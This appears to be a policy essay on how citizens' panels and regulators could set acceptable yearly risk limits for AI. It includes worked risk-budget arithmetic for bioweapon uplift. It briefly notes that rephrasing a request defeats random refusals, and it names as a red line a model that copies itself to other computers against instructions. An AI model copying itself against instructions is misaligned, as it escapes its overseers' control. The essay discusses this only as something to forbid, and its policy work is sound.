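Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as the "committed audience" for a 2023 exercise in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans about their priorities for AI safety. Having a committed audience is better than having none, but the term doesn't specify what OpenAI owed participants if it disliked their answers.

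Aaronson and Moreno use a scale, drawn up by an association of public participation specialists, with five levels of participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each level comes with a promise to the public. At the consult level, the organiser promises to report how people's views influenced the decision, and at the empower level, to "implement what you decide". A regulator consulting on acceptable AI risk could make a promise between these two, such as adopting the public's limit or explaining to parliament why it had not. It should publish this promise before anyone responds.

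The question has to specify an event, a period, a place and whose models count. For example, the question could be, "What is the highest yearly chance you would allow of AI systems, taken together, causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world?" Without "taken together", some people would answer about a single model. If twenty models then each used the full allowance, the total risk would be nearly twenty times what those people meant to allow.

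### Bringing people in

A citizens' panel chosen by lot would make the main judgement, drawing on what other groups know. Hospital staff could describe what an epidemic does to a city, specialists could estimate how likely one is, and companies could explain which safeguards they can build and at what cost. An open call would let anyone raise an argument the organisers had missed. This mix fits the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, whose respondents generally wanted several groups to share in setting thresholds.

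An open call cannot replace the panel, because the people who answer choose themselves. Aaronson and Moreno counted 73 responses in Colombia; 57.5% came from academia and only one was classed as an individual's. The American call, about AI models that anyone can download, drew 326 responses. Individuals sent 74% of them, but the anonymous responses strongly favoured open models, which suggests that enthusiasts were more likely to write in. Australia received 510 submissions and held meetings and online events with 549 participants, but did not publish who attended.

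Organised groups can't stand in for the public either, and some seem to accept this. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day assembly of 99 stakeholders in spring 2026. The resulting report called for a citizens' assembly.

The Swiss assembly that EPFL describes had 40 members and produced 20 proposals in four days. A group that size can explore reasons in depth, but it is too small to measure national opinion precisely. If 60% of a random group of 40 accept a risk, the share in the whole population could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The convener could therefore use the panel to test the question and examine the arguments, then put the same question to several thousand people with a shorter briefing. If the two groups disagreed, the regulator would have to consider whether the panel's members had learned something or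 had persuaded each other of an unusual view.

### Briefing people and collecting their judgements

All three governments in Aaronson and Moreno's study provided background material, but none made an effective effort to give citizens the information they needed to comment. A panel on acceptable AI risk would need specific information about the benefits as well as the danger, including what people would lose if the benefits were delayed. Its members could debate a limit that might delay a cancer drug by three years, but a claim like "AI may cure diseases" is too vague to weigh against a disaster.

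The panel should also see the full range of risk estimates and the reasons behind them, rather than an average. If one specialist puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100, the average of about 1 in 200 hides how much they disagree. Specialists who disagree could check each other's briefing material before the panel reads it.

The order in which panel members receive information can also affect the limit they choose. Members who learn that a limit would take a popular chatbot off the market may loosen the limit to keep the chatbot. This could be a bias or a sensible response to learning the limit's drawbacks. The convener could ask the panel for a limit before and after giving this information, and publish both answers.

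The 2023 exercise offers a simple way to collect judgements. Participants chose between pairs of statements about making AI safe, and could add their own. A convener could adapt this by offering pairs of outcomes, such as getting the drug in three years with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the disaster, or in six years with a 1 in a million yearly chance. Varying the odds would show at what odds people switch between the options.

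Everyone consulted should judge the same event on the same scale, because wording and answer ranges can change results so much. The scale should run down to at least one in a billion and include "no chance at all". The convener should also announce beforehand what share of people must accept a risk for it to count as acceptable. Otherwise a regulator could wait for the results and pick whichever share produced a convenient limit.

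### Replying and asking again

Aaronson and Moreno found officials in all three countries they studied "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop". A useful reply to a consultation would state the limit people gave, the limit the regulator adopted and the reason for any difference, as British nuclear regulators did when they accepted only part of an inspector's stricter figure. The reply should come by a fixed date, and the convener should publish the evidence with it.

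The reply should also set out when the question will be reopened. Participants at the Paris summit session wanted thresholds regularly reassessed, according to the OECD's summary. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their tests at fixed intervals and whenever training compute has grown by a set amount. They also want developers to watch for outside changes, such as criminals using language models more often.

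Most such changes call for new tests or stronger safeguards, which specialists can work out without another consultation. The limit itself needs to be reconsidered when people's reasons for choosing it no longer hold. For example, the promised benefits may not have arrived, an attack may have shown that the consequences are worse than anyone described, or a new kind of harm may have appeared that the consultation question left out. A scheduled review, perhaps every five years, would catch slower changes in opinion.

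The limit should not be reconsidered just because a model exceeds it. Otherwise, a developer could get the limit reconsidered by building a model too dangerous to meet it.

### From a public answer to a safeguard

All the figures in this example are invented. After a consultation, a parliament adopts the public's answer: a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI-caused event that kills 1,000 people. There are five developers, and the regulator gives each an equal share:

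1/10,000 ÷ 5 = 1/50,000 a year

Campos and colleagues compare such an allowance to a budget, which a developer can divide among different dangers. This developer spends its whole allowance on the risk that its new model will help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists estimate that ten groups a year will attempt an attack on this scale and that the model adds 4 in a million to each group's chance of success:

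10 × 4/1,000,000 = 1/25,000 a year

The model adds twice as much risk as the developer is allowed, so safeguards must at least halve that added risk. Under the scheme Campos and colleagues propose, a developer that could not achieve this would have to pause development.

The same calculation gives a capability threshold. A model without safeguards would be allowed to add no more than 2 in a million to each group's chance. Specialists would look for a test score that corresponds to that much help, and a model that reached it would need safeguards.

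The regulator also has to define "halve" carefully. If a model refuses half of all dangerous requests at random, someone who tries five phrasings of a request will get an answer about 97% of the time. The regulator therefore has to measure how often a determined group fails to get help, rather than how often the model refuses a single request.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of 4 in a million. The table shows how the result changes if that estimate is ten times too high or too low.

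| True increase in each group's chance | Yearly risk without safeguards | Compared with the developer's allowance | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 million | 1 in 250,000 | One-fifth | None |
| 4 in 1 million | 1 in 25,000 | Twice | 50% |
| 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 20 times | 95% |

If the last row were true and the developer had only halved the risk, the residual risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year. That is ten times the developer's allowance and twice what the public had accepted from all five developers together.

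A safety margin, which the EU's Code of Practice requires, can protect against this. To cover a tenfold error, the regulator would demand a 95% reduction. If the original estimate turned out to be right, the residual risk would be only 1 in 500,000, a tenth of the allowance, and users might have lost a useful biology tool because of the extra caution. How much to give up for this protection is also a question of values. The convener could ask whether the limit should be met under the specialists' best estimate or their most pessimistic one.

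Dividing the total equally is also a choice, and it gives a start-up with one product the same share as a company with a billion users. If a sixth developer arrived, each share would shrink to 1 in 60,000, and the first five might have to strengthen the safeguards on models they had already released. A regulator could avoid this by keeping part of the total in reserve. If the developer also wanted to release a model that was good at hacking, it would have to keep the combined risk from both dangers within the same share. Ziosi and colleagues report that current frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to add them up.

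### Three arrangements

A company, a national regulator or an international body could run this procedure, and each suits different decisions.

| Arrangement | Decisions it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company consults | How its own products behave, which dangers it tests first, a temporary limit where no law exists | It can't bind competitors and can ignore the answer |
| A regulator consults and binds companies | The national limit, each developer's share, the safeguards required | It has no authority over developers abroad |
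| An international body consults and states adopt the result | The worldwide limit, how countries divide it, red lines | It is slow, and states can refuse |

A company can act alone on only some of the results of a consultation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) recommended monitoring the effects of models after release, creating new tests for overreliance on AI, and having developers show that they enforce their acceptable-use rules. OpenAI could do all of this by itself. But the report's first finding was that people wanted regulation and rejected a "Wild West", and no company can regulate its competitors.

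Company consultations work best when the people at risk are the company's own users, who can leave if they dislike the result. A company could also set a temporary limit on wider risks. This would improve on current practice, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found almost no evidence that companies ask anyone about acceptable risk. The company would have to work hard to be believed, however. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, although respondents also named developers as their preferred regulators of AI.

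Only a public authority can keep the companies' combined risk in the worked example within the overall limit. A company that set itself a limit of 1 in 50,000 would have no control over how much risk the other four imposed. A regulator can also inspect the companies' risk estimates and stop a release, so it is the natural body to take responsibility for a country's overall limit.

National limits can still add up to a higher worldwide risk than anyone intended. If ten countries each allowed their own developers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the same kind of disaster, the worldwide chance would be nearly 1 in 1,000. An international body could set a worldwide limit and propose how to divide it, and states would then write their shares into law for national regulators to enforce. Judging by the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, this is unlikely to happen soon. In the meantime, a national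 regulator could set a provisional limit, which an international agreement might later tighten.

### Speed, weak estimates and secrecy

AI developers release new models every few months, so a consultation might be out of date before it ended. The deliberation can be short, as the four-day Swiss assembly shows, but recruiting people, preparing a fair briefing and passing a law take longer. A country can still agree on a limit before the next model exists if the limit is expressed in deaths and probabilities, because such a limit doesn't depend on the model. The regulator then only has to apply it when the model arrives. Any provisional limit for models already on sale should have an expiry date, so that a figure chosen in a hurry doesn't become permanent.

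AI might speed up the consultation. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI systems could make it easier to take part and could reveal agreement that partisan language hides. The evidence it reviews shows that parts of such systems work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably in general use. It also warns that the same technology can persuade people at scale and flatten their preferences. In a consultation on AI risk, a developer whose model summarised the discussion would also have an interest in the outcome. Using AI for translation and transcription seems safe enough if people check the results, but the panel should write its own conclusions.

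The weakness of risk estimates is a harder problem. Raman and colleagues advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety, and favour caution when data are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. A regulator could compare several safeguard rules in futures where ten, a hundred or a thousand groups a year attempt an attack, and choose one that keeps the risk within the limit in most of those futures.

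Neither approach works well when the estimates are very far apart. A rule that covers the worst case would probably block most advanced models, while a rule based on the middle of the range would be little better than a guess. The public could still help decide who bears the burden of proof. A model could stay off the market until its developer shows that the risk is low enough, or stay on sale until someone shows that the risk is too high. Raman and colleagues favour an "affirmative safety approach", which puts the burden on the developer.

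Some of the evidence must stay secret. Organisers can't tell forty strangers at which step a model helps someone make a virus, and governments won't reveal what they know about particular terrorist groups. But the panel doesn't need those details to decide how much risk is acceptable. It needs to know roughly how likely an attack is, how many people could die and how uncertain the estimates are. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the secret evidence and give the panel a range of estimates.

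The panel would have to trust those reviewers, some of whom might come from agencies that want powerful AI for themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr's observation that military organisations judge risk more by the survival of the regime than by the safety of individuals. The convener could choose reviewers from several institutions, publish their disagreements and state what kinds of evidence it had withheld. Australia kept some submissions confidential, but people could see that it had published 447 of 510.

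### Who can accept a risk for whom

Organised interests may dominate a consultation even if ordinary people make the judgement. Choosing the panel by lot stops insiders from filling it, but companies would still supply much of the evidence and could lobby the regulator after the panel had finished. Campaign groups could also do both, though with less money.

Publishing every submission and meeting would make this influence easier to see. A vote in parliament would help more, because anyone who wanted a looser limit would have to persuade politicians to change a number the public had already seen. Politicians might still give in to lobbying, but voters could find out which ones had. A vote would also fit the American tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, in which elected representatives, regulators and experts took part in setting safety limits.

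No national procedure can fully answer the objection that one country's public has no right to accept a risk for everybody else. A panel in California might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic in return for jobs and medicines that mostly stay in America, while many of the deaths would be in countries that got neither. Asking about deaths "anywhere in the world" at least makes the panel count those people. The convener could also invite witnesses or panel members from other countries, but neither step would mean that the people of those countries had agreed to the risk.

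Holding panels in several countries would bring the procedure closer to real consent, but would also expose disagreements between them. Suppose three panels accept yearly risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the countries adopt the strictest limit, one panel can deny the others benefits they badly want, such as faster research into a disease that is rare in its own country. If they adopt the middle one, people in the strictest country face a hundred times the risk they accepted. The case for starting with national consultations is that developers already impose these risks on foreigners without asking anyone, and a national limit could at least reduce them.

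Some people would reject the exercise, because asking how much risk is acceptable assumes that the answer isn't "none". They may think that no benefit could justify any chance of human extinction, or that helping to build certain weapons is wrong at any level of risk. Organisers can respect this view by asking the panel to set red lines first, and then to discuss acceptable probabilities for everything else. Members who want a ban on superintelligence could argue for one when the panel sets its red lines.

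A red line has to forbid something that inspectors can check, such as the release of a model that copies itself to other computers against instructions. It cannot require developers to rule out every chance of disaster, because nobody can guarantee that for any technology. A red line would also settle a question that Ziosi and colleagues leave open, which is whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Risk managers sometimes accept a greater danger in one place if they have reduced danger elsewhere by at least as much. A developer whose model had crossed a red line could not make that trade, however much fraud or disease the model prevented.
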